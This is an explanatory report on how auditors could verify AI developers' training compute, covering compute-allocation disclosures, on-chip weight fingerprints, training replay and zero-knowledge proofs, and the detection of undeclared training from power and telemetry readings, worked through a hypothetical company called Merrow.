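A threshold on training compute is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because much of the compute goes to inference. An extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. It searched through possible continuations before each move, then trained on the resulting positions and moves. Erben and colleagues report that the search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, 540 times as much as the training, which took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the weights would have missed nearly all of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the search as training compute, since the moves reflected the program's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

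When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, generating text can take a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, which makes the hardware estimate unreliable. Suppose generation takes 85% of the time in a reinforcement-learning stage but accounts for 20% of the arithmetic. If the chips reach 40% utilisation while updating the weights, their average over the whole stage is about 7.5%. An auditor who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the compute more than fivefold and might accuse an honest developer of under-reporting.

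Merrow could also give an innocent-sounding explanation for a utilisation of less than 9%, namely that it had spent most of the 60 days on reinforcement learning. To test this, the auditor would need separate records for each training stage, including how many tokens the model generated and how many it trained on.

The problem grows as developers put more of their compute into this kind of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have predicted such a large share a year earlier.

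Developers can also train on conversations between a model and its customers. The same computation then serves a customer and produces training data, and the developer may not decide to use the conversation until months later. A regulator could avoid having to separate training from other uses by counting all of a cluster's computation. That would be the easiest rule to audit, but it would also count failed experiments, safety tests and ordinary customer use toward the developer's total.

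### Disclosing how a company uses all its chips

Some researchers want companies to account for all of their computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposed slowing AI development by requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, to serving outside customers. Auditors with about the same access as privileged employees would check the figures.

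In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that almost any plan to slow AI development would need regular, independently audited reports on compute allocation. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how these reports could work.

Each company would keep a database of every job its chips ran. An entry would give the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Other details would depend on the job:

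- For research and development, the log would include the code and datasets, any other jobs the work started, and the AI agent that launched it, if there was one.
- For inference, whether for customers or staff, it would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the outputs fed into training. It would also include a transcript, unless the company had promised not to retain the data.
- For monitoring, it would identify the model, the tokens and the jobs that the monitor was watching.

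The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they improved the company's AI capabilities. Jobs that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work.

This partly avoids the difficulty with reinforcement learning. The outputs a model generates during reinforcement learning go into the log as internal inference, but the company still has to classify them by purpose. If they help train a more capable model, they count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen also give customer inference that feeds back into training its own category. In their example of a finished report, capabilities research and development takes 64% of the company's computing power, ordinary customer inference 19%, and customer inference that feeds back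 into training 2%.

Companies might publish such a report every two weeks. It would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing power in that category went to capabilities work, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including some of it, compared with about 45% if the share were 2%. Someone would still have to recognise the misclassified project from its description.

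An auditor enforcing a coverage rule or a deployment condition would need to add two details to the proposed database entries: the data center where each job ran and, for research and development jobs, the model that the job helped to train. Without these details, the auditor could learn how much training a company did, but not how much went into a particular model or whether the training took place on accessible hardware.

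### Why the basic method may fail

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more reason to cheat. They particularly worry that companies will use outside computing power or classify capabilities work as something else. Both could happen without a deliberate lie. If a company has to keep capabilities work below a limit, its staff will be tempted to interpret every borderline project in the company's favour.

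The August proposal describes how a company could use outside computing power by having another firm generate synthetic data or run the inference for reinforcement learning, then taking back the results. The work would appear in the first company's records as service to a customer, if it appeared at all. AI Futures Project suggested that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, which would require an auditor to check purchases as well as chips.

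Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have legal consequences. They would start by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later move them into financial reports or make them subject to a law with serious penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves. Even so, executives could lie, or employees could conceal work from them.

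*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which considers agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, also says that checking only a model's training FLOP, or only the split between training and inference, would probably not be sufficient.

Dean and Larsen estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. They base this figure on an argument about how a more robust audit would perform, not on a trial with a company. Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that they had published the proposal quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

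Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the size of the company. If the error applies to all of Merrow's computing power, it amounts to 1,200 of its 20,000 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, those chips could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is below the EU threshold. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the same 6% would be 60,000 chips, enough for a 90-day training run of about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 19 times the threshold.

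## Tying a deployed model to its declared training run

A plausible compute figure shows that Merrow could have carried out the training run it declared, but not that the run produced Model A. Merrow might have trained Model A on rented chips abroad and trained a less capable, properly documented model at its home data center.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to connect a model's weights to the chips that trained it. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights during training. The values of those weights at any moment depend on the starting weights, the training settings and every batch of data so far. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to find a second legitimate training run that produced the same values. If so, a copy of one chip's weights is evidence of what the whole cluster was doing.

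### Fingerprints saved on the chips

The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses it, copies the weights in its memory and computes a digital fingerprint of the copy. The chip stores the fingerprint where the operator cannot change it, or signs it and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. The developer keeps the copy.
2. The developer also keeps a training record. This contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order the model saw it, and full sets of weights, called checkpoints, saved at intervals.
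3. The auditor chooses chips at random, has inspectors examine them for tampering, and reads the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the copied weights and the matching training record. At a facility both sides trust, the auditor repeats the training from the previous checkpoint and compares the result with the copy.
5. If they match, the auditor examines the record to see whether the run followed the rule.

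The weights have to be copied at random moments because an operator who knew when the next copy was due could load other weights just beforehand. The developer also has to keep records of small training jobs, since an auditor cannot tell from a fragment of the weights how large the run was.

The fingerprints matter most for rules that depend on where a developer trained its model. A training record can show how Merrow produced the weights, but not which chips it used. If Merrow trained Model A abroad and brought the record home, every repeated step would still match the record. A fingerprint from a chip in the home data center ties that stage of the run to that location. If each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average, Merrow's 20,000 chips would save about 120,000 during its 60-day run, enough to cover every hour.

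### How many chips to inspect

Shavit gives a formula for s, the number of chips the auditor has to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−fTm)))] × Tm/T

- p is the probability of catching the run that the auditor wants to achieve.
- H is the threshold for a large run, in FLOP.
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the number of days the developer takes to perform H operations.
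- C is the total number of chips the developer has.
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period, in days.

The developer needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−fTm). The product of these two probabilities is the chance that one inspection finds evidence. The logarithms convert this into the total number of inspections, and the factor Tm/T divides that total among the monitoring periods.

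Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses some of them for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run over 90 days. The run needs at least 12,860 chips, or 6.4% of them. If each chip saves an average of 0.1 fingerprints a day and checks are monthly, about 95% of the chips used in the run would save a fingerprint in any given month. A 90% chance of catching the run requires about 37 chip inspections, or about 12 a month.

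The 90% chance of detection applies only to a run that reaches twice the threshold. Fingerprints from the first 10²⁶ FLOP don't show that a run exceeded the threshold, because the developer could have stopped there, so the auditor needs a fingerprint from the second 10²⁶. To have the same chance of catching a run that ends at 10²⁶ FLOP, the auditor would set H to 5×10²⁵ FLOP and inspect about 25 chips a month.

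Shavit also assumes that the chips run at full speed. This is usually cautious, because at 40% utilisation the developer would need about 32,000 chips and the auditor would need to inspect only five a month. But if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, which can double a chip's speed, the auditor would again need to inspect about 25 a month. The formula also requires a complete list of chips, fingerprints saved by every chip, and inspectors who would notice tampering.

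A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since the auditor then has more months to find one of them. Shavit calculates that this would lower the probability of detection by less than 5%, even if training took 100 times as long. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For a developer with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that the auditor would need about 60 inspections a year to catch runs of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but 24,300 to catch runs the size of GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

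In 2023, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector a year. The number of inspectors needed is roughly proportional to the number of chips, so 50 million chips of the same speed would require about 1,160. The estimate leaves out the staff and computers needed to check the training records.

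### What is missing in late 2026

Auditors cannot yet use the whole scheme. Many AI chips already have some of the security features the scheme needs, such as a check that they start up only with approved software. But the software has to find the weights in memory, and different training programs store them in different places. Shavit also knew of no simple way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computing, so operators would have to exempt some chips.

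In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed open research problems that still included how to check what code a chip runs and where it keeps the model, and how to test for forged training records. In April 2026, Ansari found that most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty were speculative or needed more research.

Inspectors can already examine chips, and researchers have tested training records on real models. Until chips can save fingerprints, an auditor could have the developer deposit a fingerprint of each checkpoint during the run, then compare the deposit times with the data center's job logs and power readings. This is weaker evidence than fingerprints saved by the chips because the developer chooses what to deposit.

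### Replaying parts of a run

Repeating Merrow's whole run would take as much compute as the original. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) suggested repeating only selected parts. The developer saves checkpoints during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, runs the recorded data through the same training program and measures how far the result is from the later one.

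Suppose Merrow's record has 1,000 segments and 10% of them are false. If the auditor replayed 22 random segments, or 2.2% of the run, there would be a 90% chance of including a false one. The replay would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips about 26 days. A few false steps are much harder to find. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calculates that replaying 10 random steps of a 200-step run would find a single false step 5% of the time, and at least one of ten false steps 41% of the time.

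The checkpoints must contain more than the weights. Most developers use training software that keeps two running averages for each weight to decide how far to change it. Xia and colleagues also save the state of the random-number generator, the position in the data and the point reached in the schedule that sets the size of each update. Without these, a replay of an honestly declared run could diverge from the original. With 2 bytes for each weight and 8 for its two averages, one checkpoint of Merrow's 400-billion-parameter model would occupy 4 terabytes, and 1,000 would occupy 4 petabytes.

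Jia and colleagues wanted to help developers prove that they owned a model, so they assumed the cheat would be a thief who had the finished weights but not the training record. An auditor's problem is harder because Merrow would have the true record to work from and might spend more on forging a false one than it spent on training. Shavit points out that later researchers defeated the original test and that nobody had proved a replacement secure.

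Some simple rules would make forgery harder. Shavit suggests that developers generate the starting weights from a short random seed, which the auditor can check. This would stop a developer from presenting the last part of a long run as a complete short one. Developers could also deposit a fingerprint of the settings and training data before the run begins, when they cannot yet know what weights will result. This does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during the run. The auditor would also have to check that the recorded outputs came from the model.

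### Why honest replays give different numbers

Two honest runs with the same data and settings can end with slightly different weights because computers round the result of almost every calculation, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the chip type and software can both affect the order in which it combines them.

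Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences by repeating single training steps on four small models. With 32-bit numbers, the distance between the original and repeated weights was at most about 10⁻⁶. It was up to a thousand times larger with the 16-bit formats that developers often use to save time. Forcing the software to use a fixed order removed the difference when the same type of GPU repeated the work, but not when a different type did.

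An auditor can accept any result within a set tolerance, but the right tolerance depends on the hardware. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, a verifier tests its own GPU, finds differences of about 10⁻⁸ and sets the tolerance at that level. It would then reject an honest developer whose older GPU produced differences of up to 10⁻⁶.

A loose tolerance makes it easier for a developer that used prohibited data to submit a forged record, listing other data that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. Suliman and colleagues tested published forgery methods. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the differences in honest records in most number formats, and about 100 times larger in the least precise one. An informed verifier would notice an error of either size. When the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100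 and used the least precise format, the error was sometimes no larger than in an honest record.

These results are encouraging for an auditor trying to detect wholesale substitution, but they cover only known forgery methods and models with at most 5.7 million parameters.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) measures the replay error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. It also proposes checks that require little enough compute to run on every segment, so the auditor can save full replays for suspicious ones.

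### Removing the differences

The AI company Gensyn has trained a language model whose training steps anyone can repeat exactly, even on a different type of processor. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the software, which fixes the order of every sum, rounds the same way on every processor and generates the same random numbers everywhere. Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for about 28 days. It published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step.

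An auditor who replays a step of this run can require the result to match exactly. But training was about five times slower than with ordinary software, so at that rate Merrow's 60-day run would take 300 days or five times as many chips. The published run was also small, at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the EU threshold. Donaghy and colleagues divide the checking of individual steps among volunteers, which would not suit a company that wants to keep its data secret.

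Exact replay has also worked for fine-tuning larger models. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Their system also uses the developer's reports to choose which steps to check, favoring those with unusual changes in the model's error or unusually large or small updates. In two tests with altered update sizes, this cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When the provider had skipped updates, the reports seldom looked unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps at random. A developer that knows the method could also make its reports look ordinary, so the auditor still has to choose some steps at random.

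### OVIG

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept that different chips give different results and try to set a better tolerance. They designed the system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight, instead of the weights.

The customer first publishes the starting model, the data and the settings. Someone then does a short honest run on several types of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. Limits based on these differences apply across their whole range, so that averaging cannot hide a large error in a few places. For most tests of cheating, Su and colleagues set the limits at three times the largest honest differences.

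The provider then trains the model, saving checkpoints up to 2,000 steps apart. After training, it posts fingerprints of the checkpoints and the final model on a blockchain so that it cannot change them later. The system chooses which intervals to check only after the fingerprints are posted. A committee replays those intervals and compares the gradients at the end.

The first interval has to start from the published model, each later one has to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last has to end at the model the customer received. An auditor could use the same kind of chain to connect Model A to its declared starting weights.

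Su and colleagues tested two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The largest, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion parameters, but most of the tests trained only 25 million of them.

- **Honest runs.** Even before the limits were tripled, the system wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. When Su and colleagues reused limits set for a different dataset, model layer, text length or GPU, it rejected at most 1.1% of intervals.
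- **Ordinary cheating.** The system caught every altered interval it checked. The provider had left out part of the data, reused old updates, lowered the numerical precision or changed the inputs.
- **Targeted cheating.** An attacker who knew the limits tried to change particular answers. Without any checks, the attack on Qwen3-4B worked 86% of the time. It never worked when the attacker had to stay within the limits.

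A test based on the distance between weights did much worse over long intervals, because small differences accumulate even when the training is honest, so the tolerance has to grow. With 2,000-step intervals, the targeted attack on Qwen3-4B passed that test every time.

Checking 5% of the intervals with a committee of five increased the computing required by 14.3%, not counting the initial measurements on different GPUs. Saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Merrow would need far more storage at the same spacing, because its checkpoints would be about 40,000 times as large as those in the test.

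The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals the committee checks. If it checks 5% of them, a provider that altered one interval escapes detection 95% of the time. Su and colleagues rely on the provider's deposit to make cheating unprofitable, and calculate that a deposit of about $493 would be enough for their test job. If Merrow stood to gain $300 million from altering a single interval, the penalty would have to exceed $5.7 billion at the same 5% checking rate. A government that wanted the model for military use might not care about the money.

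OVIG also does not protect the customer's data during an audit, and Su and colleagues did not cover attacks on the saved running averages.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to cryptographically prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. In principle, Merrow could prove that Model A resulted from a particular training program and dataset, and the auditor would not need to repeat any of the work.

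The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes a long time, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the ones before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles performance figures for earlier systems. In its comparison, the largest model whose actual training steps were proved has 10.1 million parameters, and each step took 882 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving the 80,957 steps of Gensyn's run would take more than two years, even for a model 160 times smaller than Gensyn's.

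*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed by proving only LoRA updates. The table compares the two approaches with an older system and with Liang and colleagues' own method.

| System | What the developer proves | Scale | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training steps | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| ZkAudit | Full training steps | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds per step |
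| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning steps | Two small sizes of LoRA update | 17 or 31 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | A test result for the finished weights | Up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per test at the largest size |

Proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps at 17 seconds each would take about two days. That may be acceptable for a small job, but pre-training changes all the weights and uses far more data.

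Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by not proving the training. The developer fixes the weights with a cryptographic commitment, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights predict it. Liang and colleagues estimated the proving times by adding up measurements of the main operations, not by running complete proofs. They warn that their certificates do not guarantee a model's provenance, so Merrow could not use one to show where it trained Model A.

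### From the audited weights to the users

A training record ends with one set of weights, but developers rarely deploy exactly those weights. Merrow might fine-tune Model A for customer service, compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, and update it every week. Each change alters the fingerprint, so an auditor who knew only the original fingerprint would find no match on the servers.

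The auditor could require a register entry for each version, describing the change and giving the fingerprints before and after it. Compression is usually the easiest change to check, because the auditor can run the same program on the audited weights and see whether it produces the same file. Fine-tuning needs its own training record. Replay is more practical for fine-tuning than for pre-training, since fine-tuning runs are often small and researchers have already tested the method on them.

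Weekly updates need not cause long delays. If an update takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, replaying 2.2% of it would take 1,000 chips about three hours. The auditor could let Merrow release each version once Merrow has deposited the record, then replay a random sample. Merrow would have to be able to withdraw a version that failed.

The register should also list other models whose outputs Merrow used for training. If Merrow distilled a student model from a teacher trained on hardware the auditor cannot reach, the student's training record could be genuine, but replaying the student's training would not show how Merrow had produced the teacher.

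The auditor still has to check that Merrow's servers are running a registered version. Ordinary test scores are a poor way to do this. Su and colleagues deliberately changed ten of an image classifier's answers, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. In a similar test on Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose slightly.

A better method is to send questions as an ordinary customer, repeat them on the registered weights and compare the answers. Chatbots choose some of their words at random, so the auditor would need the random seed and settings for each answer. Rounding differences can also change a word, which may change the rest of the answer. Controlling this variation is one of the problems Baker and colleagues analyse.

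If Merrow used an unregistered model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from that model. The auditor would have to take the sample from real traffic or make its own questions look like everyone else's. Otherwise, Merrow could send the auditor's questions to the registered model and everyone else's to another.

Merrow could also prove cryptographically that an answer came from the registered weights, but this is still slow. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof time of 14 seconds on a laptop for a language model with only about 250,000 parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) estimates, from tests on smaller components, that a proof for a version of GPT-2, a much larger model from 2019, would take about two minutes using 12 processors in parallel.

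One product can also use several models. Donaghy and colleagues cite an Anthropic help page that explains why Claude sometimes switches models during a conversation. The register would have to cover every model that might answer a customer, including backups used when the main model is overloaded or declines a request.

The check is simplest when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the file can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the register, without the developer's help.

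## Looking for undeclared training inside an accessible data center

Merrow's training record can show how it produced Model A, but Merrow might also have used the same chips to train a model it never declared. An auditor can look for undeclared training by measuring the electricity the chips use. Four experiments in 2026 tested ways of recognising training from power, current or similar readings. Three used real chips, at most eight at a time, and the fourth simulated a whole data center.

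### Why training leaves a trace

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results before starting the next step. They draw less power during the exchange, so the data center's electricity use rises and falls with each step, typically about once a second. Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this cycle in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effect on the power grid. In their model, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

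Power draw also fluctuates during inference, but without a steady rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the software adds new requests as it finishes old ones.

The training rhythm can be visible from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a data-center cycle of about 2.5 seconds, found in a year of grid measurements by the US utility Dominion, that engineers first mistook for a stability problem. Dominion also recorded an oscillation of almost 15 times a second for about two hours. The data center's owner traced it to backup-power equipment, so a regular rhythm does not always come from training.

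A sensor beside a single chip can pick up more detail. Unlike inference, training includes weight updates, which briefly lower the chip's power draw because they mostly move data through memory.

### A simulated meter for the whole building

Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model to simulate a power meter outside the operator's control. One large training run dominated the data center in half of the simulations, and inference dominated in the rest. Every simulation also had several small training and fine-tuning jobs running in the background.

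The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. It measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1/N) × max[ΣL − λΣ|Δk|]

- N is the number of frames.
- L is the logarithm of the power at the path's frequency, relative to the typical level in that frame.
- Δk is the number of frequency steps the path moves between one frame and the next.
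- λ is the penalty for each step.

The penalty lets the detector track a slowly drifting rhythm without also tracking random noise. In real runs, the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% after moderate drift.

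The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% when the simulated meter averaged over a full second. Ordinary billing meters, which often record one total every 15 or 30 minutes, are far too slow.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95% of the training in 43 of them. The strongest disguise made the rhythm highly irregular and could go undetected in most five-minute observations. An auditor who combined the observations, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, would catch 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13%, because almost all of them looked too much like permitted work for this test ever to flag them.

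Disguised training was also less efficient. In tests with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise that escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs required 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Another version needed 267% more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours. Nobody has measured the penalty for a large model, but if it were also 93%, Merrow's 60-day run would take about 116 days on the same chips.

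Detection was easier in the simulation than it would be in an audit of Merrow. The main run usually accounted for 90% of the AI computing load. Detection remained perfect when that share fell to 20%, the lowest value tested, or about 4,000 of Merrow's 20,000 chips. But a run on about 3,200 chips, a smaller share than any tested, could reach the EU threshold in 90 days. The simulated operator also declared mainly inference, whereas Merrow trains models openly. Merrow's declared run would trigger the detector by itself, so the auditor would have to find a second rhythm and show that it came from a different run.

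The results also depend on how realistic the simulated power is. Ko and Zhu could compare their model with public power traces and engineers' experience, but not with detailed measurements from large data centers, which companies keep private. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured data.

### Measurements from real chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, at 10 million readings a second. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% when they used only one in every 256 readings, so an auditor might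 be able to use cheaper equipment. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not answer generation.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, they trained the detector on the other three and tested it on that one. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with a large amount of inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. In the examples they reported, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

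Nvidia chips also report power, temperature, memory use and other activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their detector identified training with 98.2% accuracy. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters, and the largest run for inference had 671 billion. Both were far larger than the models in the other measured experiments, but no test used more than eight chips.

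Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds alternately improving the disguises and the detector. An early detector that had seen only ordinary work missed one disguise completely. Once the researchers added examples of a disguise to its training data, the detector caught that disguise every time. In the last round, the evader knew exactly how the previous detector worked. The improved detector caught 43% to 87% of that round's disguises that it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6% when the disguised training used several chips, because chips that train together exchange data in distinctive patterns.

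These results assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. At present, an operator who controls the software could replay readings from a permitted job while the chip did something else. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install one on every chip and protect it from tampering.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson recorded the current of a chip doing its declared work and had the monitor flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of training or of disguises. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters.

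The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, though this count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson did not test the mixture of light fine-tuning and inference that caused the most trouble in the other two measured experiments, and his disguises did not adapt to the monitor.

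| Experiment | Evidence | Largest system | Detection of the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building power | A whole data center | 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Measured current | One chip | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Measured chip readings | Eight chips | 43% on average |
| Kimpson | Measured current | One chip | At least 99.9% of windows |

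The percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different disguises and observed them for different lengths of time.

### Corrupted reference recordings

Kimpson's method depends on recordings that contain only the permitted work. An auditor would have to make them on Merrow's chips while Merrow controlled the software, so Merrow could try to run some training during the recording. The monitor would then learn to accept that training as permitted work.

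The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm level. When training made up only about 5% of the second set, the monitor completely missed one of the hidden runs. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the auditor would have had no sign of a problem.

Honest omissions from the recordings are usually easier to notice. When Kimpson left out all idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But when he included idle time only in the recordings used to set the alarm level, the alarm stayed off and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes.

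Kimpson recommends that the auditor witness the recordings and make them on several days. With a reference from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. The auditor should also test the monitor with known training, including some that resembles permitted work as closely as a disguised run would. Obvious training alone is a poor test, because the corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99% of it while missing the hidden run.

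Inspectors who check nuclear warheads against a template also have to establish first that the template is genuine. But Merrow would change its software and models much more often than a country changes its warheads, and each new kind of declared work would need new recordings.

### False alarms across thousands of chips

If one alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, 100,000 separately monitored GPUs would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour and Merrow's 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300, both too many to investigate individually.

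However, a single alarm is not enough to estimate the true rate well. Kimpson's chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours, and the alarm occurred while it was idle. There were no alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour for 100,000 chips.

Alarms are also less reliable when undeclared training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If 1% of the work in a data center were undeclared training and the rest were inference or non-AI work, about three-quarters of the detector's alarms would be false.

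To detect large runs, the auditor could add up the time chips spend in alarm instead of investigating every alarm. Suppose each of Merrow's chips is wrongly in alarm 0.1% of the time, the upper end of Kimpson's estimate for an idle chip. Over 90 days, false alarms would total about 43,000 chip-hours. An undeclared run at the EU threshold would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, so it would stand out even if the monitor missed most of it. The first stage of *EngGPT2* took only about 49,000 chip-hours, so false alarms could easily obscure a run of that size.

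The time in alarm would probably be higher in a real data center. Kimpson's declared inference came from one small model, whereas a company may serve many models to customers whose needs change throughout the day. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The later experiments measured some, but not in a working data center.

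### Metering racks and combining signals

An auditor could reduce alarms by metering racks instead of individual chips. If each of Merrow's racks held 32 chips, the auditor would need 625 meters instead of 20,000. With the 0.1% daily false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues used in their simulation, those meters would raise fewer than one false alarm a day on average. A rack meter might miss training on a few chips, but a run large enough to exceed most compute thresholds would occupy many racks.

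None of the four experiments measured a rack. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200 chips, but the pilot uses network recording and repeated computation, which the next section covers. Amodo is working on power analysis separately.

Operators may also smooth their power draw for reasons unrelated to the audit. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that rapid swings in power wear out turbine shafts and overload local transformers. Engineers are designing equipment to reduce the swings, as in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). A large enough battery or other energy store could hide the training rhythm from a meter placed where power enters the building. The auditor could instead place a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which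 has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the rack, the meter has to go there too.

Auditors can check one sensor's readings against another's. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's own readings with those from a plug-in power meter. Some disguises made the CPU work much harder, which showed up on the meter but not in the GPU's readings. During ordinary work, the two power readings rose together almost watt for watt, so a large mismatch could also mean that someone had forged the GPU's readings.

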